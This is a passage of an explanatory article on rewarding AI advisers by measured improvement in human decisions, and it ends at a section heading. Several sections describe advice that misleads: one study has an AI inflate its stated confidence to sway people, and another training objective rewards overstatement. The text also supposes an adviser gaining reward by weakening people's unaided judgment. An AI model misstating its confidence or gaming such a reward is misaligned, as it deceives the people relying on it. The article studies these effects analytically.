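# Rewarding AI advice by measured improvement in human decisions rather than standalone accuracy

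## What does it mean to reward advice by its effect on a person's decision?

An AI adviser is a system whose output goes to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a clinician might look at a vision model's risk score before deciding whether to order a biopsy, or a moderator might read a program's notes on a conversation before deciding whether it is toxic. Developers usually train such systems on how often the system's own answer is right. They could instead train them on how good the person's decision is after reading the advice. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) used simple classifiers to argue that when a person makes the final decision, developers should optimise how well the person and the AI perform together, even if this makes the AI itself less accurate.

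A human-uplift reward is a training signal computed from the decision or understanding of a person who received the advice. AI safety researchers also use "uplift" in an unrelated sense, to mean the help a model gives someone trying to do harm, such as a person trying to make a weapon.

### Rewards and scoring rules

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure gives it a numerical reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Nobody has to write the ideal output in advance, so the source of the reward matters a great deal. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual sources for language models. With a preference reward, people (or an AI judge in their place) compare outputs, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and the language model trains against the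 reward model's scores. With a verifiable reward, a program checks the model's final answer against a known correct one, which is possible in much of mathematics and coding. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, while verifiable rewards improve performance in domains where answers can be checked.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares three rewards on one task. A person reads a short social media post and judges whether a human or an AI wrote it. The model supplies a few hints, such as phrases to look for, and leaves the verdict to the reader. In the verifiable version, the model also gives its own verdict and receives +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. In the preference version, an AI judge picks the better of two sets of hints. Neither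 reward depends on the reader's decision, so hints could score well on either without helping the reader label the post correctly. In the version the paper proposes, the reward rises with the predicted chance that a reader of the hints will label the post correctly.

Some work on advice scores a reader's stated probability instead of a yes-or-no decision, which requires a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule grades a probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters can do no better, on average, than to report the probability they believe. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better.

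If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, an honest report has an expected Brier penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% raises the expected penalty to 0.30, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25. Under the log score, the honest report averages about −0.61 and a report of 90% averages about −0.76, while a report of 100% risks a score of minus infinity. By contrast, a naive rule that scores a report by the probability it placed on the actual outcome rewards overstatement, because the honest report averages 0.58 and a report of 100% averages 0.70.

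### The quantities, on one set of 100 cases

Suppose a person working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, and the AI working alone gets 85. With the AI's advice, the person gets 81.

| Quantity | Symbol | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone accuracy | S | How often the AI's own answer is right, with no person involved | 85% |
| Unaided accuracy | H₀ | How often people are right without the AI's advice | 70% |
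| Assisted accuracy | H₁ | How often people are right after seeing the advice | 81% |
| Uplift | Δ = H₁ − H₀ | What the advice adds, on comparable cases | +11 points |
| Complementarity | H₁ > max(H₀, S) | Whether person and AI together beat the better of the two alone | No: 81 is below 85 |
| Retained understanding | L = N₁ − N₀ | Accuracy on new cases once the adviser has gone (N₁), minus that of people who never had it (N₀) | These 100 cases cannot show it |

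The figure of 81 depends on how the errors overlap and how the person handles disagreements with the AI. Suppose both are right on 65 cases, only the AI on 20, only the person on 5, and neither on 10. The advice can correct up to 20 of the person's decisions and spoil up to 5. If the person accepts 14 of the 20 good corrections and wrongly follows the AI on 3 of the 5, the result is 70 + 14 − 3 = 81. Someone who always copies the AI gets 85, an uplift of 15 points without using any judgment. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would get 90, which would be complementarity because it exceeds the AI's 85.

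No real person has that last ability, and perfect rationality would not guarantee it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the room for complementarity by how well an ideal decision-maker would do when choosing between the human's recommendation and the AI's using only the information at hand. In the example, this decision-maker would gain between zero and 5 points over the AI alone, depending on how much the cases reveal about who is likely to be wrong.

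Positive uplift is much more common in experiments than complementarity. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call positive uplift "human augmentation" and complementarity "human-AI synergy", and on average they found augmentation without synergy. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers in its latest run. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between experiments, and AI agents did the searching, screening and extraction with only small human audits, so the direction of these averages is more trustworthy than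 their size. The invented example has the same pattern, with 81 above 70 but below 85.

### Subtracting unaided accuracy

The word "uplift" suggests that the subtraction does some work in training. Often it does none. Fix a case x and the people who will decide it, and let e be a candidate piece of advice. The uplift reward is

r(e) = P(correct | x, e) − P(correct | x, no advice).

Uplift is assisted accuracy minus unassisted accuracy, and the advice does not affect unassisted accuracy, so whichever advice maximises assisted accuracy on a case also maximises uplift. If one way of writing the advice raises the person's accuracy from 70% to 81% and another raises it from 70% to 85%, the second is better by four points on either measure.

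Bansal and colleagues' model has the same structure. A person either accepts the AI's recommendation or spends effort λ to solve the case alone with accuracy a, and a wrong decision carries a penalty β. The team's expected value is the sum of a term that depends on the classifier and a constant, (1 + β)a − β − λ, which is the expected value if the person always works alone. Training can drop the constant and still produce the same classifier.

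Subtraction does reduce noise. Readers may get an easy post right nine times in ten whatever the hints, and a hard one four times in ten. On raw scores, every set of hints for the easy post looks good, and the training algorithm needs many examples before the difference in difficulty averages out. Subtracting a number that depends on the case but not on the particular advice removes most of this variation. It also leaves the direction of learning unchanged on average. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so changing every reward by the same amount pushes some probabilities up exactly as much as it pushes the others down. Lambert describes a common form of this method, in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the others.

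That number can be something other than unaided accuracy. Shu and colleagues have their model write eight sets of hints for each post, then subtract the group's mean reward from each set's reward and divide by the standard deviation. If they had first subtracted an unaided score b from every reward, b would have cancelled out again, because (r − b) minus the mean of the (r − b) values equals r minus the mean of the r values. Under this widely used method, a reward for assisted accuracy and a reward for uplift give identical updates. The adviser can therefore be trained without measuring how people do alone, but that measurement is still needed to find out whether the adviser helps at all.

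The baseline matters more when the adviser, or whoever deploys it, chooses whom to advise and when. Suppose advice raises people's accuracy from 95% to 96% in one group of cases and from 40% to 65% in another. If there is only enough advice for one group, it should go to the second, where the uplift is larger, even though assisted accuracy is higher in the first. Similarly, if an adviser may stay silent, a reward based on assisted accuracy in only the cases where it spoke would favour speaking on easy ones. *When not to help* (2025) models an AI that gives or withholds advice at each step, and includes the person's chance of deciding correctly with and without advice. The value of staying silent is then the person's unaided accuracy.

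Finally, all of this assumes that people's unaided performance stays fixed. It may change when the same people use an adviser for months, and an adviser could then gain reward by making their unaided decisions worse.

Anyone reporting uplift should also state what "unaided" means. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define the behavioural value of an explanation as the expected quality of people's decisions with the explanation minus the quality without it, estimated by assigning explanations at random. This is very close to uplift, except that people in their comparison group still see the AI's prediction. A system that explains its predictions can improve decisions a lot compared with no AI, but hardly at all compared with showing the predictions alone.

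### A better decision, a better belief, or a better decider

Three objectives go under the name of helping people decide, and a reward for one is not automatically a reward for the others.

The most direct effect to reward is a better decision now. Shu and colleagues write this reward as the expected value of U(a, y), where a is the person's action, y is the truth, and U is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A person who chooses the right answer therefore scores the same whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it.

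Another objective is for the reader's beliefs to be well calibrated, so that about 70% of the things they consider 70% likely turn out to be true. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, train a language model for this. Someone reads a paragraph from the model and forecasts the answer to a related question, and the model's reward is the log of the probability the forecast gave to the correct answer. Band and colleagues say it would be ideal to train on the losses people suffer from their actual decisions, but that such data are hard to get. They argue that beliefs can serve as a substitute because a person with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate the expected loss of any course of action. Calibration alone would be a weak target, since someone who says "70%" for each of 100 cases is perfectly calibrated if 70 turn out well, even if they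 have no idea which ones will. A strictly proper score such as the log score also rewards telling the cases apart.

A reward for good decisions can miss an error in belief that would lead to a wrong decision if the stakes changed. In an example from Guo, Ustun and Hullman, a physician earns 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy that finds none, and a fixed amount in between for doing no biopsy. If that amount is 0.5, a biopsy is right whenever disease is more likely than not. If the true chance is 60% and the advice has left the physician 95% sure of disease, the physician still acts correctly, and a reward for the decision does not penalize the overconfidence. If the amount is instead 0.8, because the procedure is dangerous for this patient, the same overconfidence leads to the wrong action. Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that any decision reward can be rewritten as a proper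 scoring rule on beliefs. But this rule is coarse, because all beliefs on the same side of the threshold get the same score.

A single reward can mix the two objectives. Shu and colleagues aim at correct decisions, but they train on 1 + log q, with a floor at −5, where q is the predicted share of readers who decide correctly. They note that the logarithm preserves the ranking of different hints for a fixed post. This is true once the label is known, but the model has to write its hints without knowing it. Suppose the model can be only 60% confident that an AI wrote the post. Pointed hints would lead 90% of readers to answer "AI", while neutral hints would leave them evenly split. Expected accuracy is higher with the pointed hints (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, against 50%), but the expected logarithm is higher with the neutral ones (about −0.69, against −0.98). The log form therefore makes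 the adviser more cautious than a plain reward for correct decisions would, which may well be desirable but is a different objective. Shu and colleagues list the choice among their limitations and call for a comparison with direct optimisation.

The remaining objective is better unaided decisions later, or retained understanding. The person who copied the AI gained 15 points on the 100 cases. Without the AI, this person might score 70 on 100 new cases, or 74 if they learned something from the AI's answers, or 66 if practice mattered and they had none. The 15-point gain doesn't show which score to expect. Vaccaro and colleagues state that their large pooled estimates also don't establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skill.

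### Whose decision enters the reward

A reward based on a decision requires a decision-maker. Shu and colleagues' formula draws the decision from a distribution P(a | x, e), which describes the actions that people in a target population take when they face case x with advice e. Researchers have supplied these decisions in four ways.

The reward depends by definition on how advice affects real people's decisions. Testing advice on people is slow, though, because training requires evaluating every candidate output. That means evaluating eight sets of hints per post, over hundreds of posts, and doing it all again as the model changes.

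A reader model fitted to human data is a statistical stand-in for human readers. Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and trained a small network to predict how likely people are to answer "AI" given a post and its hints. The reward is only as good as the network's predictions for hints unlike any the volunteers saw.

A language model can stand in for the reader without collecting any human decisions, but its answers may reflect knowledge that people lack. In the detection task, a language model in the participant's role got 76.4% right, while the volunteers got 51.3%.

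An ideal rational reader is a mathematical model of someone who knows the true statistical relation between evidence and outcome, updates on the advice without error and takes the best available action. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) uses this reader to define the reward for training a language model. The language model selects findings from a text, such as a radiology report, to supplement an existing recommendation, such as a vision model's risk score. Its reward is the payoff the ideal reader could get from the recommendation and the findings together, minus the payoff from the recommendation alone.

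The reward for advice depends on what else the ideal reader is assumed to know. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an explanation computed from a case's features and the AI's prediction has no value to an ideal reader who already has both, because that reader has already extracted all the information in them. If such explanations help people, it is because people don't extract all of that information themselves. *ComplLLM* avoids a reward of zero by assuming that its ideal reader has the recommendation and the chosen findings but not the full text.

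Information that would help an ideal reader does not necessarily improve people's decisions. Guo and colleagues asked 232 online participants to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, under four kinds of assistance. Predictions from a model trained directly on the outcome carried the most information for an ideal reader, yet people who saw them were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 49.8% for people who saw only the original recommendation. Participants who saw the findings chosen by *ComplLLM* were right 60.9% of the time. *ComplLLM* was also trained using an ideal reader, so the study is not evidence against that approach. Guo and colleagues suggest that people may need information in a form they can interpret for it to improve their decisions. Their reward does not account for this, because an ideal reader can use information in any form.

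## Why can a more accurate adviser leave people making worse decisions?

On a yes-or-no question, if people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, advice can change the outcome only where the two disagree. In every such case one of them is right and the other is wrong. Let c be the share of all cases where only the AI is right, so the advice could correct the person. Let s be the share where only the person is right, so the advice could spoil a good answer. When they disagree, the person follows the AI with frequency f if the AI is right and g if it is wrong. Then

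Δ = c × f − s × g.

The AI's standalone accuracy affects c and s, but it does not determine f and g, which depend on the person and on how the AI presents its advice. Here are two hypothetical advisers, each giving advice on 100 cases to people who get 70 right alone.

| | 85% adviser | 90% adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 64 |
| Only the AI right (c) | 25 | 26 |
| Only the person right (s) | 10 | 6 |
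| Both wrong | 5 | 4 |
| How often people follow it when it is right (f) | 80% | 40% |
| How often people follow it when it is wrong (g) | 30% | 40% |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 10.4 |
| Good answers spoiled | 3 | 2.4 |
| Uplift | +17 | +8 |
| Assisted accuracy | 87% | 78% |

An adviser that is right 85% of the time might point to evidence that people can check, while one that is right 90% of the time gives only a verdict, which people accept or reject more or less at random. A reward based on improvement in human decisions would then favour the 85% adviser, although a reward for standalone accuracy would favour the 90% one.

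The formula can be rearranged to show where accuracy comes in. The AI is right on the cases both get right plus c, and the person is right on the same shared cases plus s, so c − s equals S − H₀, the gap between the AI's accuracy and the person's. Substituting this gives

Δ = f × (S − H₀) + s × (f − g).

The gain is 0.8 × 15 + 10 × 0.5 = 17 points with the 85% adviser and 0.4 × 20 + 6 × 0 = 8 points with the 90% adviser. People gain from the AI's greater accuracy only as often as they follow its good advice, and they gain more if they can tell good advice from bad. If people followed the 90% adviser as they follow the 85% one, 80% of the time when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, they would reach 89% accuracy. If they followed it equally often whether it was right or wrong, they would have to follow it 85% of the time to match the 87% they reach with the less accurate adviser.

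All this assumes that people work as hard on their own answer as they would without the AI, which may not be true. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who choose their effort based on a mistaken view of how capable an AI is, and finds that a better AI does not always improve the joint result. Suppose people who have the 90% adviser put in less effort, and their own accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. If they still follow the adviser 40% of the time, their final accuracy is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72%, only two points above the 70% they would have reached without it.

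### When it is best to follow the AI every time

For complementarity, the person and AI together must beat the person alone, which requires c × f > s × g, and they must also beat the AI alone, which requires

s × (1 − g) > c × (1 − f).

The left side is the AI errors that the person catches, and the right side is the correct advice that the person rejects. With the 85% adviser, people catch 7 errors and reject 5 correct answers, so their accuracy is two points higher than the AI's. With the 90% adviser, they catch 3.6 errors and reject 15.6 correct answers, so their accuracy is 12 points lower than the AI's.

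To beat the AI, a person has to reject its wrong advice more than c/s times as often as its right advice. That ratio is 2.5 for the 85% adviser and about 4.3 for the 90% adviser. If the AI stays at 90% and the person at 70%, but the person is right on only one of the AI's ten errors, then c is 21 and s is 1, so the person has to reject wrong advice more than 21 times as often as right advice. Someone who catches 80% of the errors they could catch must reject less than 4% of the good advice to beat the AI. Even perfect judgment would add only one point to the AI's accuracy, since the gain can never exceed s. When s is zero, rejecting the AI's answer never helps, so the best policy is to always follow it.

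*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar limit, a level of AI capability above which the AI alone does better than the person with its help. This happens in its model because the AI's information partly overlaps with the person's, but the person treats the two as separate and so counts some evidence twice. People who combined the information perfectly would always add something, however capable the AI was. So there can be a case for following the AI every time either because people have nothing to add or because they poorly combine what they know with its advice.

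### Confidence that helps people choose

To raise f without raising g, people need some sign of which advice to trust, and the AI's stated confidence can be one. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, study metacognitive sensitivity, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the AI carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A sensitivity of 1 means that every right answer carries higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. An AI that always reports the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still have a sensitivity of only 0.5.

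In Li and Steyvers' mathematical model, a person takes the AI's answer whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than they are. By their formula, someone who is right 70% of the time would reach about 84% accuracy with a 70%-accurate AI whose sensitivity is 0.92, but only about 81% with an 80%-accurate AI whose sensitivity is 0.64.

They also ran an experiment with 110 online participants, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. Participants answered, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then revise their answer. The researchers set each assistant's accuracy and sensitivity. With assistants that were right 66% of the time, participants' final accuracy was 67%, 69%, 73% and 78% at sensitivities of 0.50, 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99. Final accuracy was also 78% with an assistant that was right only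 55% of the time but had a sensitivity of 0.99, so people did better with it than with three of the more accurate assistants.

This is the most direct evidence that the reversal can happen with real people, but the study had only 21 to 23 people per assistant, and an assistant with a sensitivity of 0.99 almost always flags its own mistakes. Accuracy may still have mattered among the assistants with the best confidence. People with the 66%-accurate assistant started at 53% and improved by 25 points, while people with the 55%-accurate assistant started at 57% and improved by 21. The groups were too small to show whether that difference is real.

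An AI can sometimes make people's final answers more accurate by overstating its confidence. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had people answer two-option questions about paintings, photographs of cities, sarcastic comments and incomes. People marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then move their mark. The "AI" was actually the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. The researchers used several thousand of these responses to train two small networks, one to predict whether a person would move their mark, which happened about half the time, and another to predict how far. They used both networks to find the change in stated confidence that would most improve people's final answers, without changing which answer the AI recommended.

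The result was strongly inflated confidence. In simulation, the inflation raised final accuracy by 1.9 points. It also improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks with new participants in the United States, about 50 per task. With British participants, it added an average of 5.2 points on the painting and city tasks. The inflation did not change the AI's standalone accuracy.

Inflated confidence probably raises both f and g, which helps when people follow advice too little and the AI is right in most disagreements. The gains were indeed larger on the two tasks where the advice was 87% to 90% accurate than on the two where it was 78% accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead people, and they don't recommend the method for practical use. They also treated people's behaviour as fixed, but people who use an adviser for months might learn to discount its stated confidence.

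The objective was the log score of the person's final stated probability. This score is proper, but it encourages only the forecaster to be honest, and here the forecaster is the person, not the AI. If the person reacts too little to advice, the AI can improve their forecast by exaggerating.

### Training a classifier for its user

Bansal and colleagues changed the classifier itself. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer if its confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β), where a is the person's own accuracy, λ is the utility lost by solving a case, and β is the utility lost by making a mistake. In their main experiments the person is always right (a = 1), λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so the threshold is 75%. Below 75% the person ignores the AI, so its accuracy there doesn't matter. A classifier could therefore give up accuracy below the threshold in exchange for more correct answers above it.

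Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected payoff and compared them with classifiers trained in the usual way. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital. They had to start from a classifier already trained in the usual way, because a randomly initialised one is unsure about almost everything, so the simulated person ignores it and small changes to it don't change the payoff.

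On an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 86% to 69%, while the team's average payoff from actual right and wrong decisions rose from 0.593 to 0.654. Bansal and colleagues also tested two types of classifier on each of the four real datasets. The expected payoff, which the training maximised, rose in six of these eight comparisons, by between 0.013 and 0.066, but the payoff from actual decisions fell in all eight.

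The formula for expected payoff may be part of the problem. When the person accepts the AI's answer, the formula gives 2q − 1, where q is the probability the AI gave to the correct answer. Like the naive scoring rule described earlier, this rewards overstated confidence. If an AI with an 80% chance of being right reports 80%, it scores 0.36 on average, but if it reports 100%, it scores 0.60. The person accepts the same answer in both cases, and the real average payoff is 0.60 in both. The training objective therefore undervalues honest advice and can rise without any decision getting better.

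This seems to have hurt the team's performance on one of the credit datasets. The ordinary linear classifier gave the team an actual payoff of 0.575, compared with 0.5 for a person working alone. But its score under the training objective was only 0.487, and training turned it into a classifier that was never confident enough for anyone to use. Bansal and colleagues found the same mismatch between the objective and the actual payoff when they searched exhaustively through linear classifiers on simplified data, so it wasn't just a failure of optimisation. On some of those datasets, searching directly for the best actual payoff found better classifiers. The study supports the principle that the most accurate classifier need not be the best adviser, but it doesn't support this method of training one. It also involved no human participants.

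### Advice compared with separate judgments

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides values of f and g for real people. It reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. On average, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and people then adopted its answer 34% of the time. It disagreed and was wrong in 13% of cases, and people then adopted its answer 20% of the time. The formula gives an uplift of 21 × 0.34 − 13 × 0.20, or about 4.5 percentage points. Always following the AI would have given 21 − 13 = 8 points.

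Berger and colleagues compared advice with a procedure in which the person never sees the AI's answer. The person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The same formula applies, with f and g now describing how often the second person sides with the AI. This person sided with it 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong, which gives an uplift of about 8 points. The procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled estimate. (The rounded averages above give a slightly smaller difference.)

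The averages suggest that an independent second person is barely better at recognising good advice than the people who receive it. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong, written d′, from a general tendency to accept advice. A d′ of zero means no ability. The average rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 for people who receive advice and 0.48 for the second person. Most of the difference in their results comes from how often the final answer matches the AI's. People who have already committed to an answer are reluctant to change it, and the second person has no such commitment. However, pooled averages can hide differences between tasks, and Berger and colleagues consider both poor discrimination and reluctance important.

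The comparison also isn't quite like for like, because the second person requires extra work in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. And the researchers simulated the procedure by pairing the answers of people who had worked alone, rather than running it live.

When the AI also explained its answers, separate judgments were more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time, which is close to guessing. A second person who is guessing is a poor judge of disagreements, and people would have done better to take more of the AI's advice.

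### How often the combination wins

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis, covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (augmentation), but worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23 (no synergy). When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

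Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was 73% accurate on both. On fake hotel reviews (a different study from the one above), people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI. On bird photographs, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

That may be true, but the formula produces a similar pattern even if people's judgment of advice never changes. On average across the ten datasets, people follow right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. At those rates, if only the AI is right in 21% of cases and only the person is right in 13%, the combination scores about 3.5 points below the AI alone. If the two shares are swapped, so that the person is more accurate than the AI, the combination scores 0.2 points above the person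 alone. This is because reluctance to change an answer lowers accuracy less when the person is usually right. This effect can't explain a gain as large as the one on bird photographs, which requires people to tell good advice from bad.

Later work qualifies the average. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 update for generative AI, found a larger loss, but in an almost entirely different set of studies. That loss shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20 standard deviations when Vaccaro and colleagues leave out 8 outliers among the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. They also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this comparison is exploratory and other differences between the experiments could explain the difference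 in results.

Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. When the AI explained its answers but participants didn't get this feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, but this estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Li and Steyvers' participants did see the correct answer each time, which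 may have helped them learn how reliable the assistant's confidence was.

### Where more accuracy does help

If people follow advice at the same rate f whether or not it is right, their assisted accuracy is (1 − f) × H₀ + f × S, where H₀ is their accuracy alone and S is the AI's. Each extra point of AI accuracy adds f points to assisted accuracy. When people follow advice 90% of the time, improving the AI from 85% to 90% raises the assisted accuracy of someone who is 70% accurate alone from 83.5% to 88%. When they follow it 40% of the time, the same improvement raises it only from 76% to 78%. Very little of the AI's accuracy may carry over to people. In Shu and colleagues' text-detection task, readers assisted by a model that was right 85.7% of the time were right only about 55% of the time.

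Both meta-analyses make it unlikely that better AIs are usually worse advisers, though neither varied an AI's accuracy while holding everything else fixed. In the 2024 data, AI help improved on people's unaided performance by 0.74 standard deviations when the AI was better than the person, and by 0.46 when the person was better. The 2026 update found a difference in the same direction.

More accurate models also tend to have more informative confidence. When Li and Steyvers examined 102 variants of open language models on a reading-comprehension test, accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity had a correlation of 0.84. Some models had low accuracy and high sensitivity, so the reversal in their experiment could occur with real systems. But someone choosing an adviser from ordinary models, knowing only their accuracy, would usually do well to pick the most accurate.

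## How are advice policies learned from decisions people have made?

An advice policy is a rule for when an AI advises, whom, and in what form. A better policy can improve people's decisions even if the AI's predictions stay the same. In the formula Δ = c × f − s × g, staying silent when the AI is wrong avoids the loss, s × g, but staying silent when it could have corrected the person gives up the gain, c × f. Developers can learn a policy from records of earlier decisions that include the case, the help the person had, and whether the person then got it right.

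### A menu of four kinds of help

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a policy of this kind for an exercise prescription task in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Participants read about a fictional person, such as an obese 31-year-old cook who wanted to become more flexible, and chose the better of two sets of exercises. An exercise scientist had decided which set was right. The answer to each question depended on one of four concepts: intensity, the person's goal, a medical condition, or safety.

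The researchers simulated the AI, deciding how often its recommendations would be wrong and writing its explanations themselves. Even when a recommendation was wrong, its explanation was a true but unhelpful fact about exercise. For the cook, the explanation might be that running maximises intensity.

The policy's state, meaning what it knows before choosing how to help, has five parts:

- the person's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking (high or low, from a four-item questionnaire);
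- the concept the question turns on;
- whether the AI's recommendation is right;
- how well the person has done so far on questions about that concept;
- how well they did on three unaided questions at the start.

The concept has four possible values and each of the other four variables has two, which makes 64 states. In each state, the policy can give no help, show an explanation alone, show a recommendation with an explanation, or offer a button that reveals both.

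The reward is

r = (1 − w) × (correct now) + w × (correct later),

where each term in brackets is 1 or 0. "Correct later" refers to a test question on the same concept, which the person answers without help. Setting w to 0 rewards assisted accuracy. Setting it to 1 rewards something closer to retained understanding, although the test comes later in the same short session.

To collect training data, Buçinca and colleagues had 142 people answer 33 questions each. Nine were unaided test questions, and for the other 24 a computer randomly matched concepts with kinds of help. If people had chosen their own help instead, those who were struggling might have asked for the most, which would have made help look harmful.

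The researchers then used Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number for every combination of state and help. The number estimates how much reward follows from giving that help in that state. For each decision in the records, the algorithm makes the update

Q(state, help) ← Q(state, help) + η × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(state, help)],

where η sets the size of the step and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the current estimate is 0.60, η is 0.1 and γ is 0. A correct answer moves the estimate to 0.64, and a wrong one moves it to 0.54. Buçinca and colleagues did set γ to 0 for accuracy, so that table holds little more than the average accuracy of past participants in each situation. For learning they set γ to 0.99. The finished policy looks up the current state and gives the help with the highest number. This is offline reinforcement learning, because the algorithm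 works only from existing records and tries nothing out on people during training.

The accuracy policy mostly showed recommendations and explanations when the AI was right and gave no help when it was wrong. For people with a low need for cognition, it also sometimes offered the button when the AI was wrong, probably because offering it to them was nearly the same as giving no help. In the records, these people pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people with a high need for cognition.

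### What people achieved with the learned policies

Buçinca and colleagues tested the policies on new participants in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of correct answers while help was available, then the percentage on the unaided test afterwards, adjusted for pretest scores.

| Support | Experiment 1, high need for cognition | Experiment 1, low | Experiment 2, high | Experiment 2, low |
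|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained for accuracy | 75 / 61 | 70 / 56 | 75 / 63 | 77 / 62 |
| Policy trained for learning | 66 / 61 | 68 / 66 | 67 / 60 | 68 / 62 |
| Policy trained for both | not tested | not tested | 72 / 64 | 73 / 62 |
| Always recommendation and explanation | 67 / 63 | 65 / 64 | 69 / 63 | 67 / 58 |
| Always explanation only | not tested | not tested | 69 / 62 | 70 / 66 |
| Random choice of help | not tested | not tested | 68 / 65 | 68 / 62 |
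| AI alone | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |

The accuracy policy improved decisions, beating constant recommendations with explanations by 5 to 10 points in both groups in both experiments. Random help did no better than constant help, so variety alone does not explain the improvement.

Complementarity was less consistent. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition achieved it, with 75% against 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. In the second, people with a low need for cognition achieved it, with 77% against the AI's 73%. That is two of the four cases, though Harvard SEAS, the engineering school where Buçinca did the work, describes the learned policies as achieving complementarity "in many cases". Because the successful group changed between experiments, there is little reason to think that the policy suits one type of person better.

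A more serious limitation is that the policy's input included whether the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep the experiment simple. But there were only two options, so a system with this information could always recommend the correct set of exercises by switching to the other set whenever the AI was wrong. A fair test of complementarity would therefore compare the policy's results with a machine that is right 100% of the time, not 71%.

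Even with perfect timing, people left a lot of good advice unused. If participants in the first experiment had taken all of the AI's correct advice, and had been right 59% of the time when the AI was wrong and the policy gave no help, they would have reached about 88% accuracy, 13 points more than the better group.

The experiments show why withholding advice can help. In the first one, people who saw a wrong recommendation with its explanation answered 63% of those questions incorrectly, and with the explanation alone they answered 72% incorrectly. Unaided people were wrong about 41% of the time overall. A true but irrelevant explanation apparently misled people more on its own than when it came with the wrong recommendation.

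### Why learning was harder to improve

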